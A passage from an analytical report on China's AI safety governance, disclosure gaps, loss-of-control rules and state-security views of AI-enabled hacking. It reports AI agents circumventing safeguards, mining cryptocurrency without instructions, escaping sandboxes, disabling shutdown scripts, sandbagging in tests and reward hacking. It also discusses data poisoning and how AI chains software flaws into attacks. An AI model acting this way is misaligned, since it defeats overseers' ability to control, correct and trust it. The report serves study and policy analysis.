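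Researchers designed many of these experiments to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Two other cases are more informative because they happened during development. The team building ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that the agent had connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, until security systems detected and stopped it. In September DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its production training system had looked for answers through unintended channels, trying to forge user requests and circumvent safeguards. It tightened its access controls in response. Researchers also reported that Kimi K3 had got past a testing environment.

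DeepSeek's disclosure partly supports the warning, in the paper Thorbecke cites, that agent behaviour can be "untrustworthy". It is also further evidence that Chinese developers can see this type of risk. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit, told Reuters that these were the same warning signs American laboratories see, appearing "in less capable systems", and that misbehaviour becomes harder to respond to as agents improve. This evidence suggests that the capability lag affects how much damage a misbehaving agent can do much more than whether it misbehaves.

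### Evaluations by Chinese institutions

Chinese researchers produced much of the evidence above, so the country has people who can look for frontier risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a strategy for managing those risks together with evaluation results, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as building on global best practices. The laboratory tested recent frontier models in seven areas:

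- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development without human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

In each area it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk, at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. Every model fell in the green or yellow zone, below the red line. This somewhat supports the view that the worst risks had not yet arrived, but the finding applied to frontier models in general, and all the models tested were older than GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and K3.

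In a later round, the laboratory found that contaminating only 1–5% of the training data made models dishonest, even in unrelated areas. It also examined how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. Neither problem obviously requires a huge training run, so a developer with few chips could encounter both.

State-backed testing has also expanded. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. An earlier issue, #24, describes tests in which a state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023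 to 50–60 a month by mid-2026. However, growth in research does not mean that companies test each new model before release.

### What developers publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of the 31 had results published by launch. The timing is especially important for open-weight models because developers cannot recall them.

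Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading AI companies reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. This figure is more favourable than SemiAnalysis's, but the two are compatible because Concordia AI counts companies and SemiAnalysis counts releases. A company that tested one important model and published nothing about 50 others would count fully towards Concordia AI's figure and barely affect SemiAnalysis's.

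Nine developers cannot have trained 857 frontier models, so the SemiAnalysis total must include many small models and variants for which a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations would be excessive. The share for flagship models could be much higher. Concordia AI's figure doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were or which dangers they covered. Neither count includes unpublished tests, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all say they test their systems regularly.

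There is also no comparable American figure, so neither count can show how much less Chinese developers disclose. The closest thing to a common scale is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies from both countries. It found the top three companies substantially ahead of a second group of Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and two American companies, xAI and Meta. All five had major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that when the institute surveyed nine companies for its 2026 edition, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and France's Mistral did not respond. The best American companies clearly disclose more than most Chinese ones, but nationality does not fully explain which companies disclose less.

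CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. All the findings on those risks described here come from outsiders, who could test the model because its weights were open.

How much should silence reassure anyone? Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous behaviour. If it does, the developer will test for it, find it and publish the result with probability *d*. After hearing nothing, the observer should lower the estimate to:

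(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

If *d* is 90%, the estimate falls to about 9%, so silence is very informative, but if *d* is 10%, it falls only to 47%. The value for Chinese developers is unknown and varies between companies and dangers, but the disclosure counts suggest that it is usually closer to 10%. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment made the same point about accidents, telling Reuters that outsiders don't know whether China has had an incident like the Hugging Face attack, since companies might not report one.

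Developers who have tested their models carefully can infer more from a lack of reported problems than outsiders can. An engineer at Moonshot or Z.ai whose thorough evaluations found nothing alarming would be a much better source than Xu, who cited no tests. But outside testers have already found cyber abilities and weak safeguards in K3 and GLM-5.2 that the developers' own evaluations should have caught.

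## How Chinese regulators and scientists treat loss of control

Chinese regulators began warning about loss of control in September 2024, two years before Xu suggested that people in China might not yet perceive frontier risks. They have revised the warning every year since, and in the latest version they say that some of what they once described as a future possibility has already happened. But most of these texts are guidance, and the rules that companies must obey deal mainly with other dangers.

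### From a future scenario to reported incidents

The first AI Safety Governance Framework did not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, eventually competing with humans for control. The 2025 version began this sequence with a sudden leap in intelligence. It also added a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later linked that principle to threats to human survival, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune.

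The 2025 version also went further on weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) point to its warning that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The drafters wanted developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. For extreme cases of lost control, they suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". They were vaguer about open-weight models, proposing only stronger assessment of how a model's flaws spread to those built on it.

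TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, with models optimising and recursively improving themselves. It asks whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. The preface gives no evidence that self-acceleration has begun and doesn't identify the developers concerned.

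The main text is more specific. A model pursuing a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box then describes three kinds of incident, which the drafters attribute to industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue a task.
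- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped it and broke into real systems outside.

The last item closely matches what American agents did in July. The drafters name no company, so the box doesn't show whether they also had Chinese models in mind. But they describe the problem as growing with models' autonomy, and they don't exempt developers who are short of compute.

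TC260 classes models' deception of their testers as an "inherent" risk, meaning one that comes from the technology itself. It still classes a general escape from human control as a "secondary" risk, alongside AI's effects on society. Xi and the Foreign Ministry have used the same two categories, so when Chinese officials mention inherent risks, the term now includes this deception.

Loss of control also appears among the cyber risks. An agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack another system and, in a serious case, cause a large-scale incident without warning.

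The document calls innovation and development the first priority. It also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

### What the drafters ask of developers

Version 3.0 covers agents in more detail than the training of frontier models. In the Chinese text, the appendix on managing agents takes up nine pages, while the guidelines for developing models and algorithms take up about two.

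According to OhmyNews, the appendix recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. It also recommends that a person approve high-risk actions, and that operators withdraw a retired agent's credentials and shut down any leftover processes. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

These are sensible precautions against the failures seen so far. Colville recounts in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that, in the July incident, OpenAI's agents first escaped their sandbox through an internal software tool with internet access. Tighter permissions might have closed that route, but they would help less against a model that hides its abilities during testing, because its operator would not know it needed tighter limits.

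Testing is the weakest part of the plan. CCTV News quotes Li Yangchun, of one of the institutes that drafted the framework, who wants to combine companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said regular professional testing was still missing for safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components.

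The framework is voluntary. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it in the state broadcaster's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) as a yardstick that regulators can use to measure companies. He also thought that companies that followed it would earn more trust from customers. Companies that expect frequent dealings with the regulator may well treat such guidance as more than a suggestion, though the regulator could not punish them simply for departing from it.

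### Agents that misbehave at work

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The term seems to cover agents that go wrong during ordinary tasks, even without self-awareness or a desire for power. Under the policy, developers are to become better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users should know which decisions an agent makes autonomously and should keep the final say.

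The policy calls for improvement without setting a minimum, so its practical force will depend largely on the standards that follow. According to an unofficial translation, *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026), it supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public safety, but generally only encourages companies to build products that meet the relevant standards.

MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported on 30 July that Chinese authorities had recently approved a project to write a mandatory national standard for AI agents. Standard-setters had also published draft requirements for how agents interact with one another and with external tools. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

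OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people were already using, was the immediate cause of much of this activity. Cybersecurity authorities, state media and senior officials responded to it, and Concordia AI expected the episode to speed up work on standards considerably. Tsinghua University and Ant Group proposed a security framework for the agent, while CAICT and two universities found and patched a vulnerability. People can run such an agent even if their country has no frontier laboratory, so China was exposed to this risk through people's use of the agent.

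Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a report that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report focuses on leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about human control.

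On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, raised concerns closer to those of the American laboratories, calling for special vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, cross safety boundaries and attack real production systems.

So two weeks before Xu's remarks, a senior regulator had described a kind of risk that Xu thought people in China might not yet feel.

### What binds developers now

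| Text | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Services offered to the public, with a security assessment for those that could sway opinion |
| Standards on labelling (2025) | In effect | Marks on AI-generated content |
| Rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents (2025) | Binding | Serious incidents, which organisations report to the authorities |
| Policy on agents (May 2026) | Government policy | Detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour |
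| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | The full list of risks, including deception and loss of control |
| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once in force, still in drafting in September 2026 | The safety of agents |

Most of the binding duties begin when a company offers a service to the public, and they focus on what the service tells or shows people. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China wrote its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. None of the duties in the table requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, which is among the dangers that most worry American laboratories.

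China's newer AI rules cover a wider range of subjects, including measures introduced in July on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI. The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes these measures as part of a shift from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules. The revised Cybersecurity Law also has a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause created no new legal requirements. It also found that new guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

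China still has no general AI law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding legislation and could keep its influence through yearly updates to the 2025 framework. That may have changed in 2026. In August, a Foreign Ministry official spoke of speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times, and by October experts had produced their own draft AI laws, which have no official standing.

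### Scientists who want to act before a disaster

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have treated catastrophic risk as urgent since at least 2023. That year Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the participants signed a statement about cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reports their warning that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

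Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is more concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. On 30 September he argued in *Study Times* that nobody should develop or deploy it until it is guaranteed to be controllable. He cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's trouble with their agents, and wanted people to remain involved in any recursive self-improvement. If countries kept putting competition before governance and hiding problems, he wrote, an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would eventually happen.

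Zeng's argument appeared in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials. Colville thinks many of Zeng's ideas will be new to its readers. Zeng asked them to prepare before a crisis, which is nearly the opposite of waiting until developers feel the risk.

CAICT, the industry ministry's influential think tank, does not share Zeng's priorities. It ranks risks partly by the severity and likelihood of harm. CAICT discusses models that resist alignment (training meant to make them follow human intentions) and even AI self-awareness, but Concordia AI reports that CAICT gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority. Geopolitechs thought that academic debate had limited influence on policy. Zeng's article is therefore good evidence that Party officials are hearing the argument, but much weaker evidence that they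 accept it.

### The developers' promises, and who pays for safety research

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious threats and be open about what the models could and could not do.

The promise of openness has had the most uneven results, as the low disclosure counts suggest. Colville finds that many Chinese laboratories also have no whistleblower policy. There are some signs of investment in safety staff, such as the new safety department at ByteDance that Concordia AI reported in October. It is hard to attribute this to the commitments, because by then the summer's incidents had given every developer a reason to act.

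Developers also have a commercial reason to study misbehaving agents. In reward hacking, an agent scores well on a task without doing it as intended, so training can reinforce the cheating. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that reward hacking was "not a bug that can be patched" but a result of sustained training towards an imperfect goal. Moonshot found that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems. In September another Alibaba group compared its latest model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers. The group did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

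This work would probably continue without any pressure from regulators. Research into dangers that don't interfere with training, such as help with biological weapons, might not, so independent money would be especially useful there. Such money appears to be scarce. Zeng's institute works under the Beijing municipal government, CAICT belongs to a ministry, and developers pay for their own research. Foreign foundations might fill the gap, but a 2017 law requires overseas non-profits to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor. State funding gives researchers access to officials, but it may make them reluctant to publicise a failure that the government or a leading company would rather keep quiet.

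### Preparation or signalling

Beijing may be preparing for risks it takes seriously, or it may be producing texts that look responsible but change little of what developers do.

The framework's history favours the first reading. Within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling, are now in effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was mainly for a domestic audience, partly because the CAC released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. Companies also contributed. Version 2.0, which warns of AI escaping human control, lists Xu's company, Huawei, in its acknowledgements.

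Binding rules can change what developers do, but not always in ways safety researchers would like. Z.ai publicly listed software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found and that the company said were already public. It later took the list down and said future findings would appear in state databases. Colville attributes the change to the government's control over how companies disclose vulnerabilities. China's incident rules likewise direct reports to the authorities and don't require a public account. If a Chinese AI agent broke into another company's systems, the government might respond firmly while outsiders learned very little.

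The second reading is stronger for the most extreme risks. The standards already in effect cover content, which Beijing already regulated, and officials admit that guardrails are not routinely tested. Z.ai has openly made superintelligence and recursive self-improvement its goals, and the framework's warning about self-acceleration doesn't require the company to get permission. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice, and Version 3.0 keeps that priority.

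Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium argued on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and plans more regulation, but rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem. That would explain why officials write rules for how deployed AI agents behave but don't limit the pace of frontier research.

On the evidence so far, China's preparation looks real for agents but mostly limited to statements for biological misuse and self-improving AI. The mandatory agent standard will be the best test of whether the preparation for agents is real. If it sets specific tests that agents must pass, and regulators enforce them, developers will have to look for loss of control whether or not they believe they face that risk. A standard that mainly requires internal procedures would change much less.

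## How the Ministry of State Security assesses foreign models

Chinese regulators' texts on loss of control deal mostly with systems that Chinese companies build or run. Chen Yixin's article of 13 September 2026 deals mostly with how foreigners could use AI against China and what Chinese users give away by using foreign products. Independent evidence supports much of his account of how AI is changing hacking, but no matching rise in attacks had appeared by mid-September. Chen did not claim that anyone had used an American model against China.

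### The six risks and the seven measures

Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reprinted Chen's article the evening it came out. In the first of the article's three parts, which Cowhig translates, Chen sorts Xi Jinping's statements on AI governance under eight headings. The first heading treats AI as a strategic industry, and the second makes innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement. So the minister accepts from the start that China should develop AI quickly.

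The second part lists six risks. The table follows the Chinese text in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

| | Risk | What Chen describes | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumours and hostility cheaply | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| 2 | Cyberattack and defence | Faster discovery of software flaws and development of malware, which endanger critical infrastructure | Some countries and organisations |
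| 3 | Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies who gather data with AI, Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign products, and insecure open-source agents | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless users and faulty tools |
| 4 | Unequal development | Entity lists, technology controls, monopolised standards and closed-source ecosystems | Countries that lead in AI |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information and laws that lag behind | The technology and its pace |
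| 6 | Warfare | AI that helps armies with intelligence, decisions and the choice of targets, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Whichever side uses AI better |

Most of these risks involve foreign actors. The fifth is closest to the regulators' concerns, but Chen's discussion of it is about bias, privacy and who is responsible for automated decisions. Loss of control is not one of the six headings, although the safety framework released the next day treats it as a central problem.

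The third part contains seven measures, which United Daily News' *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* gives in order:

1. Strengthen the Party's leadership, including its control of the internet and of data.
2. Coordinate AI security across fields and departments.
3. Improve monitoring and early warning, with a supervision platform and regular guides to preventing risks.
4. Put more effort into scientific and technological innovation.
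5. Improve the legal system.
6. Find new ways to inform and mobilise the public.
7. Deepen international cooperation.

The third and fourth measures are the most concrete. Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that the guides are for companies and government departments, and that the innovation measure covers chips, development frameworks, application software, shared data pools and a national network of computing centres. The supervision platform could help directly with the infrastructure threat if it checks networks for flaws, but it would have more to do with the first risk if it mainly monitors what people do with AI.

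The article is new mainly because the head of the security service signed it and named two foreign products in it. The ministry had already issued public warnings about AI in 2023, so some press reports were wrong to call the article its first public statement on AI. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告*, which relays the *New York Times*, calls it Beijing's highest-level and most detailed statement so far on AI's security risks. That seems too strong, since Xi had spoken about AI's risks in July, and the safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 describe far more risks than Chen does.

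### What Chen says about Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Chen presents the two models as signs of a wider change. He writes that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws and the development of malware, and making both easier to turn into weapons. As a result, he says, hacking is entering a stage of industrialised flaw-finding, fully automatic attack and defence, and AI fighting AI. Some countries and organisations, he writes, can now find flaws in bulk, link them into attack paths and complete complex hacking tasks. He says this sharply lowers the skill and money an attack requires and puts China's critical information infrastructure at serious risk. Chinese law uses that term for networks and systems whose failure would seriously harm national security or public life, such as those in energy, finance, transport and telecommunications.

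Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, points out that Chen gives no example of an attack. Martin notes that Chen does not allege that either model has been used against China. Chen also doesn't identify the "countries and organisations", which could be American intelligence agencies, criminal gangs or both, and he doesn't accuse Anthropic or OpenAI of helping them.

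His claim is therefore about what attackers could do. It has four steps: a model finds flaws faster, it links them into a working attack, attacks take less skill and cost less, and attackers reach critical systems before anyone has repaired them. The evidence is better for some steps than for others.

### Finding flaws faster

In a June speech covered in IT168's *周鸿祎ISC宣布打造中国版Mythos，360联手信创巨头发起“磐石之盾”安全协作计划* (2026), Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that for 30 years the balance between attackers and defenders had depended on flaws being hard to find. Only a few top experts and state teams could keep finding valuable ones. If AI makes discovery easy, he said, large numbers of flaws that have sat unnoticed in old software for years will be found.

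AI systems were already finding software flaws in large numbers before Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the AI company XBOW took first place in the American rankings of HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws to companies, after submitting more than a thousand. According to Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day flaws, meaning flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, across all major operating systems and browsers.

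That is a developer's claim about its own model, but Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, broadly agrees after trying Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. In *Project Glasswing*, Cloudflare calls the model a real advance, with fewer speculative findings and clearer instructions for reproducing a flaw. Cloudflare is not fully independent, because it had early access as Anthropic's partner, but it knows its own code and also reports results that are less flattering to Mythos. Other general-purpose models found many of the same underlying flaws in the same set-up.

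This fits Chen's description of Mythos as a sign of a trend. It also means that attackers without access to Mythos could still find flaws, because weaker models can do much of that work.

### Linking flaws into an attack

Serious attacks usually combine several flaws, each of which might look too minor on its own to fix quickly. In one example from Cloudflare, a program keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker exploits this mistake to read and write memory at will, uses that access to redirect the program, and finally takes control of the whole system.

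Cloudflare found that Mythos differed most from other models at this stage. It worked out how to fit the pieces together, wrote code to trigger the suspected flaw, ran it in an isolated environment and tried again if it failed. The other models tended to find an interesting flaw and explain clearly why it mattered, but stop without showing whether anyone could exploit it.

Moving through a network requires a longer chain. UK AISI's 32-step exercise is the best available test of this. Small differences in reliability matter a great deal over so many steps. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack with probability:

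*p*³²

A model that succeeds at 93% of steps finishes about one attack in ten, which matches Kimi K3's results. At 98.4% per step, it finishes about six in ten, close to the results of the best American models. These percentages are only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step, but they show how a modest improvement per step could make an unreliable attacker dangerous.

The success rate also depends heavily on the test. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cites a GovTech assessment in which Mythos wrote working exploit code on its first attempt more than 83% of the time. On ExploitBench, the best American models managed only about half. The British exercise had no defenders, so a well-monitored Chinese power company would be a harder target.

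### Lower cost and skill

The models clearly save money, since UK AISI put the cost at under $100 a run for those it priced. The evidence that they reduce the skill people need is more mixed.

Zhu Wenlei, chief executive of the Chinese security company Chaitin, told a national cybersecurity forum on 14 September that hacking had been moving from craft to industry since 2025. He expects attackers to combine finding flaws and scouting targets in an automated production line, with many agents working around the clock, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *从被动防御向主动协同、智能防御转变* (2026). A case from China suggests that the barriers to entry are already falling. Martin reports that, days before Chen's article, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude for an "autonomous vulnerability research program". The group found several zero-day flaws in a major security product,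 and Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

But students who can run such a programme may already be very good at hacking. Cloudflare's experience also shows how much organisation the work still takes. When it simply asked a coding agent to find flaws in a large codebase, the agent wandered. A single session might usefully cover less than a thousandth of 100,000 lines of code before the agent ran out of working memory. Cloudflare got good results only after building software that did four things:

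- gave each agent a narrow question, such as whether a particular function allowed one kind of attack
- had a second agent, with different instructions and a different model, try to refute each finding
- separated the question of whether the code had a flaw from whether an outsider could reach it
- ran many small tasks in parallel and then removed duplicates

An experienced team can build this much more easily than a beginner, though Mythos helped Cloudflare build it. For now, AI probably gives more help to capable attackers than to novices.

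A campaign described by American security researchers at Unit 42 supports the same conclusion. A Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek, through an agent framework, to choose targets, look up their vulnerabilities, gather tools and start attacks without human intervention. However, the confirmed damage came from the parts the attacker carried out by hand. The case also shows that attackers can automate a campaign against infrastructure without an American model.

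### Exposure before repair

Yang Xiaoning, Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, told the same forum that attackers and defenders now compete on a timescale of hours, while the industry takes about 43 days on average to repair a high-risk flaw. Utilities may well take longer, because installing a patch can mean shutting down equipment that people depend on.

A simple formula shows why faster discovery makes this worse:

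unrepaired flaws = flaws discovered per day × average days to repair

An operator that learns of 100 serious flaws a year and takes 43 days to repair each one has about 12 unrepaired at any time. If AI increases discovery tenfold and repairs take just as long, that number rises to about 118. To bring it back to 12, the operator would have to repair each flaw in just over four days. These numbers are illustrative and describe a single operator, but the backlog will grow at any organisation that learns of flaws faster without repairing them faster.

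Yang spoke three days before Xu. Their remarks are compatible because Yang was discussing attacks from outside, regardless of whose model the attackers used. But Yang's remarks show that at least one senior person at Huawei already feels the effects of more capable AI on security.

### Many more flaws, but no matching rise in attacks

If all four steps were already happening at scale, cyberattacks should be rising along with discoveries of vulnerabilities. Martin writes that reported vulnerabilities have reached record levels since June, but that observers had not yet seen a proportionate increase in attacks.

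The record number of reports supports the first step, but it doesn't show that networks have become less safe. Many reports come from defenders who want the flaws fixed. Software could be safer at the end of a year with twice as many reported flaws if the people responsible fix them quickly enough.

Several things could explain why attacks have not risen to match. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, and attackers with weaker models may still struggle to turn a flaw into a working attack. Some intrusions, especially by spies, take months to discover. A shortage of flaws may also never have been the main limit on attackers. Yang said attackers used to get in mostly with stolen identities and passwords, and that exploiting flaws has only recently become their most important route. They could therefore be changing their methods without attacking more often.

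The first and third explanations give the most reason for caution, because access will widen and some intrusions may yet come to light. By mid-September, though, the evidence was strong for Chen's first two steps and partial for the third, and the claim that more attackers are reaching critical systems was still a forecast.

### Why exclusion from access matters

Models that make it easier to find gaps in software also make it easier to patch them, according to WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it also launched Project Glasswing, in which 45 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, worked with it to find and repair flaws. This gave them a head start over any attacker who later obtained a similar model.

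Chinese companies had no such head start. Zhou calls the result "one-way transparency". HotNews.ro's *China anunță că are un model AI la fel de puternic*, which relays Reuters, reports his argument that American organisations could use models like Mythos to examine critical software and systems while Chinese companies could not get comparable tools. He said China had already faced one such period, when foreign hacking groups hid in its networks for years, unseen by defenders. In the second period, he said, the attackers would also be faster and far more numerous.

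Officials appear to share the worry. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous people familiar with the matter, that Beijing was increasingly anxious that someone could turn Mythos against China. According to the report, officials also resented that Anthropic denies China access even for ordinary use. They were preparing possible responses in case Washington acted first, including sanctions and adding American AI companies to a restricted-entity list. Anthropic does not operate in China, so such a penalty would be mainly symbolic. Chen's public article makes the reported anxiety about Mythos easy to believe.

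Countries other than China were also shut out. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a less powerful version of Mythos to all destinations and all foreign nationals. For a time, defenders in allied countries faced a similar problem, though Washington had no reason to want them to stay exposed.

One weakness of the exclusion argument is that other models detect many of the same flaws as Mythos, as Cloudflare found. A Chinese bank could therefore use an available model to find much of what Mythos would find in its software. The bank would have more trouble telling which findings were dangerous, and its engineers would waste time on false alarms, so exclusion makes defence slower and more expensive but not impossible.

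The other weakness is that some of Glasswing's benefits reach China anyway. If Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, Chinese customers who install the update get the fix too. But this does little for the Chinese operating systems and databases that Beijing wants its critical infrastructure to use. Switching to domestic software reduces dependence on American suppliers, but it also means giving up the software that Glasswing's members are checking most thoroughly.

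### China's own flaw-finding tools

Chinese companies have responded mainly by building their own tools. At a Beijing security conference in June, 360 released Tulongfeng, an agent system that searches for flaws, and Zhou said it has the same ability as Mythos. 360 combines models with expert experience and a library of known flaws rather than relying on one very powerful model. It also started an alliance called Rock Shield, which gives operators of critical infrastructure and makers of Chinese chips, operating systems and databases early use of 360's tools. The *Global Times* compares the alliance directly to Glasswing in *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* (2026).

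The evidence for 360's claim of parity with Mythos is thin. The company said in June that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest are not necessarily false alarms, since many may have been awaiting review or gone through other channels, but the total is weak evidence of quality. In October CAICT published its first assessment of flaw-finding agents. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reports that Tulongfeng was the first in the country to pass, on 12 requirements covering variety of targets, difficulty of tasks, degree of automation and accuracy. This is better evidence than a company's speech, but it does not show that Tulongfeng matches Mythos.

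Cloudflare's results help explain reports that Chinese models had caught up. TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from June that Chinese systems matched Mythos in some cybersecurity settings, with a new Z.ai model as the main example. In government tests a month later, the best Chinese models were well behind the leading American ones at building complete attacks. Both findings can be true if Chinese models are now good at finding flaws but still much weaker at linking and exploiting them.

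If so, exclusion hurts Chinese defenders less than Zhou suggests, because most of their work is finding and repairing flaws. Tencent's article, published two days after the Mythos announcement, cites security experts who predicted that open-weight models might catch up within six months. An open-weight model as good as Mythos would end the exclusion of Chinese defenders, but it would also let every ransomware group turn flaws into working attacks cheaply.

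Other Chinese specialists have focused on speed of response. Wu Hequan, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, compared the old approach to putting out fires one at a time, and said it will always leave defenders a step behind a swarm of agents. He wants AI to hunt for threats and respond automatically. Practitioners quoted in The Paper's *网络安全防护方式迎变化* (2026) said that finding flaws and then patching them would no longer work as a basic approach. They also expected demand for security products to grow strongly, and Zhou's company, Huawei and Chaitin all sell such products, which is a reason to treat the industry's more dramatic statements with some care.

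### Leaks through relay services

Chen's third risk includes large-scale leaks that require no advanced attacker. He writes that some Chinese users cause them by putting sensitive information into foreign AI products, which sends it abroad. The ministry had addressed one form of this in a June 2026 notice on relay services, intermediaries that give users in China unofficial access to foreign models.

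A typical relay works like this:

1. The operator obtains accounts with a foreign developer, often many of them, through people or companies outside China.
2. It gives each customer a key and the address of its own server, which the customer enters into a chat program or coding tool in place of the developer's address.
3. The customer's request goes to the relay, which replaces the customer's key with one of its own and forwards the request to the developer.
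4. The answer returns by the same route, and the relay charges the customer for the text processed.

The relay has to decrypt each message before forwarding it, so its operator can read everything that passes through, even though messages are encrypted on the way to the relay and on the way to the developer. The operator can copy and sell source code, contracts, passwords and customer records. Stored questions and answers are also useful for distillation. A counter-intelligence ministry would be most concerned that the foreign developer receives the data, which happens even if the operator is honest.

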